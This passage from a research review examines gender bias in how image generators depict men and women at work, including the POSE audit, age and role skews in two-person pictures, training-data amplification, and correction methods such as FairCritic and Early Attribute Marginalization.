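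Goffman also noticed that when advertisers showed a man in a kitchen or nursery, he might do nothing, look ridiculous, or work under the supervision of a woman who knew how to do the job. An audit that only counted who did the housework would classify such a picture as breaking a stereotype.

In some of the pictures Goffman collected, a woman takes the deferential pose next to another woman. He concluded that these pictures have two roles, a leader and a follower, and that the people who fill them need not be a man and a woman.

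His collection can't show how common any of this was, because he picked pictures to fit his themes. He wrote that the method needs only "a small amount of perversity and wit and a large batch of pictures", though he included nearly all the role reversals he came across. When researchers later counted his cues in magazine advertisements, they found light touch and lowered posture fairly often, but relative size, function ranking and family grouping were rare, so an audit of those three would need many pictures.

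Goffman suggested that readers imagine each picture with the sexes switched, to notice what they would otherwise take for granted. With an image generator, an auditor can make the switch by changing one word of the prompt and keeping the same seed.

### How POSE compares a man and a woman

POSE uses pairs of prompts such as "A realistic photograph of a woman working as an engineer" and the same sentence with "man". Chakraborty and colleagues ran them on Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ, another open model. They chose 20 occupations in which women make up from 2.9% (electricians) to 92.1% (hairdressers) of US workers. Each generator drew 50 pairs per occupation to find and measure differences, and 50 more to test a correction method. It also drew 50 men and 50 women from prompts that named no job.

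Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then describes each picture under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, attire, grooming and objects. It must not mention gender or infer status. Software groups similar phrases from these descriptions into visual concepts, such as "holding a tool", and drops the rare ones, leaving 533 to 599 per generator.

The researchers freeze this list before they compare men with women, so they can't select concepts that happen to show a difference. Gemini then checks the pictures again and labels each concept yes or no, because a free description can leave out something visible.

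Some concepts, such as beards and make-up, mainly signal the requested gender. POSE tracks these separately and does not count them as depiction bias. It divides the others into structure (activity, gaze, body position, framing and objects) and presentation (expression, clothing and details such as jewellery).

For occupation p and concept k, the gap is

Δ(p, k) = (1/n) · Σ [w(s, k) − m(s, k)]

where the sum runs over n seeds. The value w(s, k) is 1 if the woman's picture for seed s shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and m(s, k) is the same for the man's picture. A positive gap means that the concept is more common in pictures of women.

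A generator may also depict men and women differently when no job is involved. POSE therefore subtracts the gap in the job-free portraits, which gives a difference-in-differences (DiD):

DiD(p, k) = Δ(p, k) − Δ(no job, k)

The invented example below has 50 pictures of women and 50 of men for each kind of prompt. The first four columns of numbers give how many pictures show each concept.

| Concept | Women, job | Men, job | Women, no job | Men, no job | Gap, job | Gap, no job | DiD |
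|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing a task | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Smiling | 35 | 20 | 30 | 20 | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Bare shoulders | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | +0.60 | −0.60 |

Two thirds of the gap in smiling is present when no job is named, and naming a job adds the rest. Bare shoulders have the largest difference-in-differences (DiD) although the working pictures show no gap, because work clothes remove a difference that the portraits had. The real portraits had a gap of about that size. Readers therefore need both the gap and the DiD, since a large DiD can mean that naming a job reduced a difference.

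The first row shows a weakness in the design. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the gaps for working and posing are zero by construction in portraits without a job, because nobody in them has a task to do. Subtracting zero cannot show whether the job caused the gap or any activity would have produced it. A better comparison for these concepts would be a man and a woman doing something unrelated to work, such as reading a map. The angle of the head is better evidence that the job matters, because portraits could have shown a gap in it but did not.

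### What the four generators drew

In all four generators, women were less often performing a task or looking down at their work, and more often idle, posing, or in a portrait-style shot. Men more often had the tools of the job, such as a hose, a mop or a gavel, as well as watches and glasses that the prompts did not mention. The setting could also change with gender, as when a male hairdresser was shown in a barbershop.

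PixArt-Σ tended to draw the man working and the woman posing in 18 of the 20 occupations.

POSE also gives each image a single score for how closely it resembles the generator's usual depiction of women in the other 19 occupations. The table shows the average difference between the woman's score and the man's, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The last column counts the occupations with a structural gap clearly above zero.

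| Generator | Structure | Presentation | Occupations with a clear structural gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 1.15 | 12 of 20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.61 | 1.42 | 15 of 20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 1.47 | 16 of 20 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 1.59 | 19 of 20 |

If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, FLUX's 0.56 means the woman had the higher structural score in about 71% of pairs. For PixArt-Σ the share would be about 80%, and without bias it would be 50%. The tendency is strong, but a substantial minority of pairs go the other way. The paper's example pictures make the contrast look starker than it usually is, because for each occupation the researchers picked the pair with the largest structural gap among those where their correction kept the requested gender.

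Expression and clothing differed about two to three times as much as structure. In FLUX, for example, the share of pairs in which only the woman smiled was 34 percentage points higher than the share in which only the man smiled.

The size of the gap in activity depends on which model describes the pictures. The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 answer the same questions as Gemini about a sample of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures. Gemini's answers showed women performing a task 6 percentage points less often than men, while Claude's showed a gap of 19 points.

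The sample had 200 uncorrected pairs. If the man and the woman differed on this point in 30% of them, the margin of error would be about ±7.5 points, so Gemini's figure on its own could be due to chance, but Claude's could not. The two models agreed on the direction of every main gap. They also agreed closely on whether a person was looking at the camera (kappa 0.92), but less closely on whether the person was performing a task (kappa 0.65). No human labelled the pictures, so it is unclear which model's figure is closer to what a viewer would see.

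The structural gap was larger in occupations with fewer women. The rank correlation between women's share of the workforce and the size of the gap was −0.48 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, −0.64 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, −0.61 for FLUX and −0.40 for PixArt-Σ. All but the last were statistically significant. A user who asks for a woman in a male-dominated job, perhaps to counter a stereotype, is therefore more likely to get a woman who poses. The pattern rarely reversed, even in jobs where women are the majority.

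The occupations with the largest gaps differed between generators. Rank correlations between the generators ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, so an auditor cannot use FLUX's result for engineers to predict another model's. The study tested four open models with a single prompt template, so results for commercial products could also differ.

### Women look younger

Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, although no prompt mentioned age. The average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 years in PixArt-Σ. In the three generators other than PixArt-Σ, the gap was larger for better-paid jobs, so women shown as lawyers, doctors and executives looked especially young compared with the men. PixArt-Σ showed no such link with pay, and its largest gaps were for janitors (23.7 years) and teachers (18 years).

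The age gap also appeared in portraits without a job, so the job is not its only cause. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated ages with a classifier. Their published checks against other measurements cover held objects and body position but not age. If the classifier tends to underestimate women's ages, the true gap is smaller.

Online photographs have a similar pattern. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues analyzed nearly 1.4 million images from five platforms and found women represented as younger than men across occupations and social roles, according to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*. Generators that learn from such pictures could pick up the age gap, though the analysis doesn't test this.

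If a picture shows a male and a female lawyer side by side and the man looks nine years older, viewers may take him for the senior partner. POSE never put its men and women in the same picture, so it can't show whether the age gap persists there. A generator might draw two colleagues closer in age because they are in the same scene.

### Smiles, head angles and unrequested objects

Earlier audits measured fewer cues, which the researchers chose in advance. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* found that DALL-E 2 showed more women than men smiling and with their heads tilted down, particularly in mostly female occupations. These differences were larger than in Google Images.

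The result for head angle seems to contradict POSE, in which men more often looked down at their work. But a lowered head can mean either deference or concentration, and to tell them apart an auditor also needs to record what the person is looking at.

Findings on smiling are more consistent across studies. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) examined pictures of people at work from two commercial image generators, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram. In the DALL-E 3 pictures, 66.7% of women and 27.6% of men were smiling. In the Ideogram pictures, 74.5% of women and 33.3% of men were.

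Some of these differences appear even when the prompt names no occupation. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, used such prompts to generate 1,344 portraits with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL in March and April 2025. For 768 of the portraits, the prompt specified a man or a woman, and the researchers measured three cues that earlier work had linked to low status.

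| Cue | Men | Women | Platforms with a clear gender difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture that the face fills | 13% | 10% | DALL-E 3, Midjourney |
| Curve of the lips when smiling | 14.0° | 16.6° | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 5.6° | 7.7° | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL (small) |

Weinmann and colleagues had planned to count smiles but instead measured how strongly people smiled. A count would have missed the difference in the second row, because everyone in the DALL-E portraits smiled, as did 97% of the people in Stable Diffusion XL's, but fewer than 1% did in Midjourney's. Only DALL-E 3 showed all three differences, so these cues vary between generators, as those in POSE do.

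The prompts for the other 576 portraits didn't specify gender. Women made up 73% of the people generated for "a person" but only 23% for "a competent person", and Stable Diffusion XL generated no women in 64 pictures of competent people. So a word that implies ability can change who appears, even when the prompt doesn't name a job.

A gender word can also change the rest of the scene. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) took ordinary photo captions containing "person" or "people", made a feminine and a masculine version of each, and ran all three versions with the same seed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. Software then identified the objects in the images. Objects named in the prompt generally appeared at similar rates for men and women, but the objects the model added differed.

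Wu and colleagues score each object by the share of its appearances that came from masculine prompts. For captions from one photo collection, Stable Diffusion 2.0 had a score of 0.31 for "child", meaning the software found a child about 2.2 times as often with the feminine wording. The score for "family" was 0.11, or about eight times as often with the feminine wording, and the score for "baseball team" was 0.91, or about ten times as often with the masculine wording. Changing "man" to "woman" can therefore change who else is in the picture, for example by adding a child for her to look after.

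### What a picture of two people adds

POSE can't show whether a woman looks at her male colleague while he works, because he isn't in her picture. The multi-person audits described so far, such as Wan and Chang's, also mostly leave out such cues. Tang and colleagues' emergency scenes come closest, but they show people in danger and bystanders rather than colleagues of equal rank.

To measure relative status, an auditor could ask for a man and a woman with the same job in one picture. The prompt has to name both genders, because a neutral one may not produce a mixed pair. In the uncorrected examples that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön present, groups of two, three and four sheriffs all consisted of men. With both genders fixed, labellers could record:

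- **Position:** who is nearer the camera, and who stands while the other sits.
- **Gaze:** whether each person looks at the other, at the work, at the camera or elsewhere.
- **Activity:** who holds the tools, who demonstrates, and who watches.
- **Touch:** who guides the other's hands, or has an arm around the other's shoulders.

A still picture can't directly show who is speaking. Labellers could look for one person with an open mouth or a raised hand while the other pays attention, and mark pictures without these cues "cannot tell".

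A simple score for each cue is the percentage of all pictures in which the man has the leading position minus the percentage in which the woman does. A generator may put whichever person the prompt mentions first in front, and the invented results below show how this could distort the score.

| Prompt | Man in front | Woman in front | Side by side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man and a woman, both engineers" | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
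| "A woman and a man, both engineers" | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Both orders together | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

An auditor would report twice the actual gender difference using only the first wording, and no difference using only the second.

Pictures in which neither the man nor the woman leads can't be used to compare how often each does, so the auditor has to generate extra pictures. If a fifth of the pictures show the two side by side, the auditor has to generate 250 to get 200 with a clear leader.

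The audit also needs pictures of two men and of two women, like the same-gender stories in Xu and Wang's test. If one of two female engineers usually stands in front of the other, uneven placement is part of how the generator composes a scene, and the bias is in which gender gets the better place.

Height needs a different test because men are taller than women on average. The auditor could give the man and woman unequal jobs, then swap them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the man is 12% taller than the woman when he is the CEO and she is the assistant, but only 6% taller when the jobs are reversed. The average, 9%, is the height difference associated with gender. Half the change, 3%, is how much the senior role adds for either person. Both people should be standing at the same distance from the camera, or perspective will distort the result.

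POSE's labelling method would also need to change, because it has Gemini describe "the main person" in the picture. With two people, Gemini would first have to pick one, and if it tended to pick the man, the descriptions would already contain a judgement about status. Marking the figures A and B at random and asking the same questions about each would avoid this.

It is also uncertain whether viewers read each cue as a sign of rank. The person in front may look like the leader, or like an assistant showing something to the boss behind. An auditor could test this by turning the pictures into silhouettes that hide gender as far as possible, asking people who seems to be in charge, and giving weight to the cues that predict their answers.

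## Where does the skew arise, and what happens when it is corrected?

The gender skew in single portraits largely reflects the photographs the models learned from. The wording of the prompt and the first denoising steps also affect it, and researchers have tried corrections at each of these stages. The most successful correction for pairs checks a batch of pictures, then adds advice to the prompt. It cut DALL-E 3's Stereotype Score for two people with different jobs from 47 to 2. But a correction that works at one stage doesn't show that the skew began there, and no study appears to have traced the division of roles between two people to its cause.

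### Does the model exaggerate its training data?

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned images from the web, so researchers can compare what the model saw with what it draws. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations. For each one they took 500 training images whose captions named the job, and generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They kept only images with a single face and used software to label gender. Their measure is

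amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, 25% of the training images showed women but only 10% of the generated ones did, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points. This is odd for a model that learns by imitating its data, but the captions explain most of it. About 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, and they did so more often when it was unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The test prompts never mention gender, so the model's images should be compared with training images whose captions don't mention it either. Among engineers in those training images, 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images.

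| Training images used for comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions without gender words and worded like the prompts | 4.35 |
| Original captions, reused as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure somewhat understates amplification, because many of the reused captions state a gender and the model nearly always generates that gender. For reused captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Stable Diffusion therefore mostly reproduced a skew that was already in its training data. Wherever the skew comes from, users who ask for an engineer still get women in 10% of images.

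Part of the skew could also come from the model's text encoder, which OpenAI trained on data it has not published. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the encoder's contribution from the rest of the skew.

The single-face filter removed every training photograph of a manager with an assistant, so the study has no evidence on pairs. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tests how well the gender balance of a social category in the training data predicts the balance in 100 generated images of that category. Auditors could extend this method to pairs by counting how often real photographs of a manager and an assistant show each of the four gender combinations, then comparing those counts with the counts in generated images. There appears to be no published count of this kind.

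### Does an unrelated setting weaken the stereotype?

A model might draw mostly female nurses because its training photographs of hospitals show mostly women. If so, moving the nurse to a park should change the proportion of women. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 92 jobs, using prompts with no setting, with a setting and activity that suited the job, and with an unrelated setting and activity. The study generated 66,240 images with FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, and used a vision-language model to label 30 attributes in each.

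For the jobs with the strongest stereotypes, the setting hardly mattered. Each of the four models drew about 99% of nurses and at least 98% of dancers as women, and at least 94% of mechanics as men. These shares varied by at most 8 percentage points across the three kinds of setting. The researchers chose these jobs to illustrate how the skew can persist across settings, so the results don't show how much setting matters for a typical job.

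Unrelated settings made the images of different jobs look more alike, but did not make the images within each job more uniform on average. The study's measure of concentration runs from 0, when all labels for an attribute are equally common, to 1, when every image has the same label. Its headline figure, the average with the images of all jobs pooled, rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When Kolli and colleagues calculated concentration for each job and then averaged the results, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. The measure also covers attributes such as lighting and camera angle, so the rise in the headline figure is not a rise in gender bias.

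That gender persisted suggests models associate it more with the job title than with the workplace. This fits with learning from captions, although the study didn't examine training data. It also didn't test interactions between people. A second person may matter more than a change of scenery, since the construction workers in Wan and Chang's test changed from all women to mostly men when DALL-E 3 drew them with somebody else.

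### Retraining on single faces

Developers can counteract a learned association by training the model further. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) does this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model generates a batch of images for one occupation, and a classifier estimates the gender of each face. An algorithm then finds the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to a chosen distribution, and training pushes the model towards them. The training objective also penalises changes to the rest of the picture.

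The researchers trained the model on prompts for one face, then tested it on prompts for two or three people with the same job. Across all faces, the average gap between men's and women's shares for an occupation fell from 43 to 18 percentage points with two people and from 42 to 16 with three. The correction therefore carried over from portraits to groups of colleagues, but it used no information about roles, and the tests included no pairs with different jobs.

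The researchers also compared which parts of the model to retrain. In single portraits, retraining only the text encoder reduced the gender gap from 67 to 23 points, and retraining only the image network reduced it to 22. Adding five trainable tokens in front of the prompt reduced it to 24. Because the text encoder and the image network can each compensate for the other, these reductions don't show which one caused the skew.

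### What happens to the prompt before the picture starts

Wu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 encode gender-neutral prompts closer to their masculine versions than to their feminine ones, and that the same pattern holds during denoising. They conclude that the bias starts in the text encoding. This closeness is only a correlation, but it shows that a prompt with no gender words can be skewed towards men before the model starts generating the image.

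Some newer generators use a full language model instead of a simple text encoder. The developer gives this language model a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions for interpreting and enriching what the user typed. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use simple text encoders. Those with language models followed prompts more closely but had a larger demographic skew on average, at every level of prompt detail. The two groups differ in many other ways, such as their training data, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause.

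Removing the system prompt is a better test, because everything else stays the same. Without it, encoded prompts such as "A botanist" had weaker associations with gender, and text decoded from them contained fewer gendered words. The demographic traits in the decoded text matched those in the finished pictures 64% of the time. This may be only slightly better than chance, since text and pictures that were each 70% male but otherwise unrelated would agree on gender 58% of the time.

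Park, An and colleagues also built a correction called FairPro. The language model looks for stereotypes that the user's request might invite, then writes a new system prompt for that request. The aim is to keep any trait the user specified and vary the others. FairPro reduced the demographic skew and barely changed a standard score for following prompts, which went from 0.877 to 0.874 for Qwen-Image. Each benchmark prompt is about one occupation, so FairPro's effect on images of two people is unknown.

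### Prompt rewriting and the second person

Prompt rewriting makes such changes in readable text. OpenAI already had a related technique for DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the technique was applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied.

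ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts for DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that people in early test images tended to be white, young and female, so the company tuned the rewriting to specify more varied people. The model's original tendency to draw women may help explain why DALL-E 3 drew mostly women in Wan and Chang's single portraits, even for jobs such as carpenter. Those portraits may reflect that tendency more than a successful correction of job stereotypes.

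The tuning modestly raised the score on OpenAI's own measure of whether rewritten prompts met its guidelines, from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the prompts again would have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without that step to limit delay and complexity. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* made the instructions public. One rule was that "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or race". For single portraits, ChatGPT can follow this rule by asking for a male CEO in some pictures and a female CEO in others.

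The rule is less helpful for a picture of a CEO and an assistant, because it applies to each occupation separately and doesn't set how often each combination should occur. ChatGPT could make the picture look diverse by asking for one man and one woman, and still make the man the CEO most of the time. Language models did something similar when Entezami, Lan and Endres had them assign students with equal skills to software teams. No published study appears to have tested whether rewriting fails this way for pairs, so this remains a hypothesis.

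Any product that reveals the rewritten prompt would be simple to test. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes how its Azure cloud service rewrites every DALL-E 3 request by default and returns the new text with the image. An auditor could submit "a CEO and an assistant" 200 times and count the genders in the rewritten prompts. If they mostly specify a male CEO and a female assistant, the rewriting step causes the skew. If they leave gender open or balance it, and the pictures are still skewed, the image model is the cause. Wan and Chang's scores come from the finished pictures, so they can't separate these two causes.

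Rewriting could also introduce gender without using gender words. Plitsis and colleagues found that details such as "pink", a child or the act of reading made their image model more likely to draw a woman. If a rewriter gives the assistant a pink folder and the CEO a dark suit, counting words like "man" and "woman" would miss the effect.

### Telling the model to be fair

A user can also ask for fairness directly. Wan and Chang added the condition "if all individuals can be" either role "irrespective of their gender" to their paired prompts. They tried it on the pairs of senior and junior colleagues and on the five most stereotyped occupations for each gender.

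| Pairs | SS without the instruction | SS with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Most stereotyped occupations | 92.00 | 26.00 |
| Senior and junior | 18.98 | −11.12 |

The large skew in the first row became moderate, while the moderate skew in the second reversed, so that women held the senior role more often than men. Wan and Chang call this reversal overshooting, but it is uncertain. The original score of 19 had a margin of error of about 14 points. With the same margin, the new score of −11 would lie between −25 and 3, a range that includes zero, or no skew. Still, a fall of 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction clearly changed who got the senior role, but the user could not control by how much.

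The same kind of instruction has had much less effect on models with ordinary text encoders. Shen and colleagues found that it lowered the average gender gap in Stable Diffusion 1.5's single portraits only from 67 to 56 points. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on differences in how men and women in the same job are shown, and it removed only 14% to 18% of the job-related gap. One possible reason is that DALL-E 3 has a language model that can interpret the instruction and rewrite the prompt to fit, while a simple encoder turns "irrespective of their gender" into a few more numbers associated with gender.

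### FairCritic: check the pictures, then adjust

Wan and Chang's own correction, FairCritic, bases its advice on what the generator has drawn. It works in a loop:

1. DALL-E 3 generates several pictures from the paired prompt.
2. GPT-4 with vision looks at them together and judges whether they are biased.
3. If it finds a bias, it writes guidelines for reducing it, for example by asking for more diversity in who has which role.
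4. DALL-E 3 generates new pictures with the guidelines added.

The loop can repeat, but the researchers ran it at most once to save computation. The table gives the resulting scores and men's share of each role, calculated from those scores.

| Role | SS before | SS after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped job | 49.74 | −1.38 | 75% | 49% |
| Female-stereotyped job | 45.00 | 5.38 | 27.5% | 47% |
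| Senior | 20.38 | −1.96 | 60% | 49% |
| Junior | 17.60 | 11.40 | 41% | 44% |

The overall score fell from 47.38 to 2.00 for different jobs and from 18.98 to 5.09 for rank. These are the best published results for role skew in pictures of two people.

A total near zero can hide a change in which people appear together, as it did for rank. Men's share of the senior roles fell by 11 points, but their share of the junior roles rose by only 3, so FairCritic must have produced more pictures of two women. Before the correction, pairs of men were slightly more common than pairs of women. The scores imply that afterwards pairs of women outnumbered pairs of men by about 7% of all pictures.

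FairCritic also needs a batch of images, since one picture can't show a bias. A product using it would have to generate extra images for each request or keep a record of earlier ones. The critic must also recognise who has which role, and it may have the same difficulties as other automatic judges of two-person pictures.

It is also unclear how much seeing the pictures contributes to the critic's better result. Its guidelines are longer and more specific than the plain fairness instruction, and that alone might explain the improvement. A control with equally detailed guidelines, written without seeing any pictures, would settle this. Wan and Chang tested FairCritic only on DALL-E 3.

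### The first denoising steps fix the layout

The prompt influences every denoising step, but the early steps matter most for what people are doing. Chakraborty and colleagues compared a picture of a man with a picture of a woman in the same job, generated from the same seed. After each step, they decoded the model's current prediction of the finished image. The difference in layout between the man's and the woman's picture reached about 80% of its final size within the first 10% to 20% of the steps. The person's gender became recognisable at about the same time.

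The researchers then had the model follow a prompt for a man during the early steps and a prompt for a woman afterwards. By the time of the switch, 57% to 81% of the finished pictures' layout was already set. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, only 50% to 81% of the pictures showed a woman, although the prompt had asked for one during most of the process. In PixArt-Σ, gender formed later, so the early prompt had less effect. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between text and pictures, because the researchers changed only the prompt that the early steps followed.

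Their correction, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), is meant to keep the early steps from committing to either gender. At step i, it moves the noisy image x(i) in the direction

v(i) = ½ · v(x(i), man) + ½ · v(x(i), woman), for i ≤ K

v(i) = v(x(i), requested gender), for i > K

where v(x(i), man) is the direction the model predicts from the prompt for a man, and K is the step at which EAM switches to the user's request. Averaging the two directions favours layouts that are plausible for both a man and a woman. If a user asks for a woman working as a chef, the early steps settle on a person cooking, and the later ones make that person a woman.

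If the switch comes later, the images share more of their layout, but the requested gender may be lost. The researchers therefore chose the latest switching point, K, at which a classifier still recognised the requested gender almost as often as in ordinary images. K was 6 of 28 steps for FLUX and 20 of 50 for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

| Generator | Structural score before | Structural score after | Job-related gap remaining | Requested gender shown |
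|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 40% | 100.0% |

EAM reduced POSE's structural score by 79% to 97%. The results are less favourable on a second measure, which adds up the remaining gaps for individual features regardless of direction. The two measures can disagree because opposite gaps cancel out in the structural score. With Fair Diffusion, an earlier method, the structural score for Stable Diffusion 2.0 fell to 0.02, but the total of the individual gaps grew to 129% of its original size. Fair Diffusion had reversed some of the differences, so that men now posed where women had before.

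Averaging the encoded prompts is simpler than averaging the predicted directions. On FLUX it removed about as much of the structural bias, but only 84% of the pictures showed the requested gender.

EAM takes about 1.2 times as much computation as ordinary generation and needs no retraining. It is much less effective on features that form late. Differences in expression and clothing fell by only 13% to 28%, and the age gap by 29% to 40%. In the generator with the largest age gap, where women looked 9.1 years younger than men on average, a 40% reduction would still leave a gap of more than 5 years.

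All of these pictures show one person whose gender the user has specified, so EAM doesn't determine whether the CEO or the assistant is a woman. The researchers didn't try the method on pairs, but if the user specified both genders, the early steps could average "a male CEO and a female assistant" with "a female CEO and a male assistant", so that the CEO gets the same place and posture in both versions. The later steps would then have to put each gender on the right figure, which may be harder with two people.

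### One correction for everyone, or one for each person?

The Embedding Arithmetic method encodes prompts for several professions with and without a description such as "Black female", then averages the differences. The resulting list of numbers represents the description. Adding it to a new encoded prompt applies a single correction to the whole scene, steering it toward that description.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön developed Spatially Gated Steering to apply a different correction to each person in an image. Denoising runs as usual until step 4 of 21 on FLUX, when a small network uses the image model's attention maps, which record how strongly different parts of the picture are linked, to outline each person with a mask. The program then randomly picks one of eight combinations of race and gender for each person.

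From step 4 to step 10, the image model makes one ordinary prediction and one extra prediction per person, using a prompt shifted towards that person's assigned group. It combines them as

v_final = v_base + λ · Σ M_i · (v_i − v_base)

where v_base is the ordinary prediction, v_i is the prediction for person i, and M_i is that person's mask. The mask is 0 outside the person's outline, so each correction acts only within it. The number λ sets the strength of the steering. After step 10, the model finishes the picture normally.

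The timing is a compromise. Starting at step 2 changed people's demographics more reliably but damaged the background, because the people were not yet distinct enough to outline. Starting at step 6 left too little time to change the demographics. This fits the finding that the layout settles early, and suggests that a person's apparent gender can still change for a while after their position is fixed.

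The next table compares the methods on the benchmark of 30 occupations, where everyone in a picture has the same job.

| Method | FLUX entropy | FLUX gender split | SD 3.5 entropy | SD 3.5 gender split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.524 | 80 to 20 | 0.549 | 68 to 32 |
| One correction for the scene | 0.285 | 72 to 28 | 0.319 | 65 to 35 |
| Separate correction per person | 0.794 | 75 to 25 | 0.832 | 62 to 38 |

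The single correction improved the overall gender split on both models but nearly halved within-image entropy, so the people in each picture became more alike. Separate corrections made the people in each picture much more varied. In side-by-side comparisons, 65 human raters favoured Spatially Gated Steering for diversity over each alternative in about 9 in 10 judgments. Its pictures matched the prompt about as well as those from every other method except Embedding Arithmetic, which did much worse.

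Most of the gain on FLUX seems to come from race. The entropy score combines race and gender, and the gender split moved only from 80/20 to 75/25, a smaller improvement than with the single correction. Random assignment would produce an even split if the steering always worked. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's results therefore support separate steering as a way to vary the people in a picture, but on FLUX it corrects gender bias only weakly.

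### Random assignment and roles

Spatially Gated Steering doesn't identify which figure is the CEO. Random assignment could still remove role skew, because each figure would be equally likely to be a man or a woman whatever their job, and all four gender combinations would be equally common. But this depends on the steering succeeding, and on FLUX the gender deviation fell by only 17%. If a role gap shrank in the same proportion, a gap of 47 points would fall to about 39.

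Random assignment also does not account for the user's request. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön acknowledge that a request for "four male doctors" would still get a random mix, and suggest adding a step that switches the steering off when the prompt specifies a trait. That step would not be enough for a request for a female CEO and a male assistant, because the program would have to identify which outline belongs to the CEO before it could protect or change that person's gender. It would need the same information to set different target gender shares for different jobs.

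The outlines and the steering also become less accurate when a scene has four or more people who partly hide one another. Each extra person adds computing time. On the researchers' hardware, an uncorrected picture took 7.8 seconds, one with two corrected people took 12.3 seconds, and one with four took 16.8 seconds.

### Causes that remain untested for pairs

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön attribute bias in scenes with several people mainly to semantic leakage, in which one person's features blend into another's during denoising, but this can't explain the male CEO and female assistant by itself. In an example OpenAI gives from DALL-E 3, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside an Asian man with a guitar, and the violinist tended to look Asian too. This didn't happen when the guitarist was African. Leakage of gender would make two people more alike, giving two men or two women.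 But nearly all of the pairs of senior and junior colleagues in Wan and Chang's test seem to have been one man and one woman, so something else must have made their genders differ.

The skew could come from a pattern in photographs of two people, a choice made during rewriting, or the effect of the second job title on how the model encodes the first. Nobody appears to have separated these possibilities. The early denoising steps fix the layout in pictures of one person, but nobody has shown that they also determine who gets which role.

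An auditor could directly test the effect of the second job title on an open model without prompt rewriting. The auditor could start with "a CEO and a lawyer", switch to "a CEO and an assistant" after a set number of denoising steps, and repeat this with earlier and later switches from the same seeds. If the CEO is more often a man when the switch comes early, the word "assistant" affects the CEO's gender during those first steps. If the timing makes no difference, but CEOs are still more often men in pictures that used "assistant" from the start than in pictures that never used it, the effect must come later. The test requires a model that shows the skew in pairs, and so far the published evidence of that skew covers only DALL-E 3, whose denoising steps outsiders can't control.

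## What would an unbiased distribution of roles be?

Researchers disagree about which distribution of roles would be unbiased, and data alone cannot settle the question. A fair generator could give men and women equal chances of every role, match the current workforce, deliberately reverse stereotypes, or follow a target that the user sets. For pictures of a CEO and an assistant, equal chances imply a Stereotype Score (SS) of 0, while matching recent US labour figures gives a score of about 38, which would count as clear bias under the equal-chances standard.

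### Equal chances for every role

Wan and Chang define a fair model as one that is equally likely to draw a person with feminine or masculine traits, whatever the person's occupation or level of power. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of research on image generators, calls this demographic parity.

The main argument for an even gender split in each role is that the prompt "a CEO and an assistant" doesn't mention gender, so a generator that favours a male CEO adds an assumption the user did not make. An even split also needs no labour data and sets the same target in every country and every year. It keeps new pictures from repeating an imbalance that may partly result from past discrimination.

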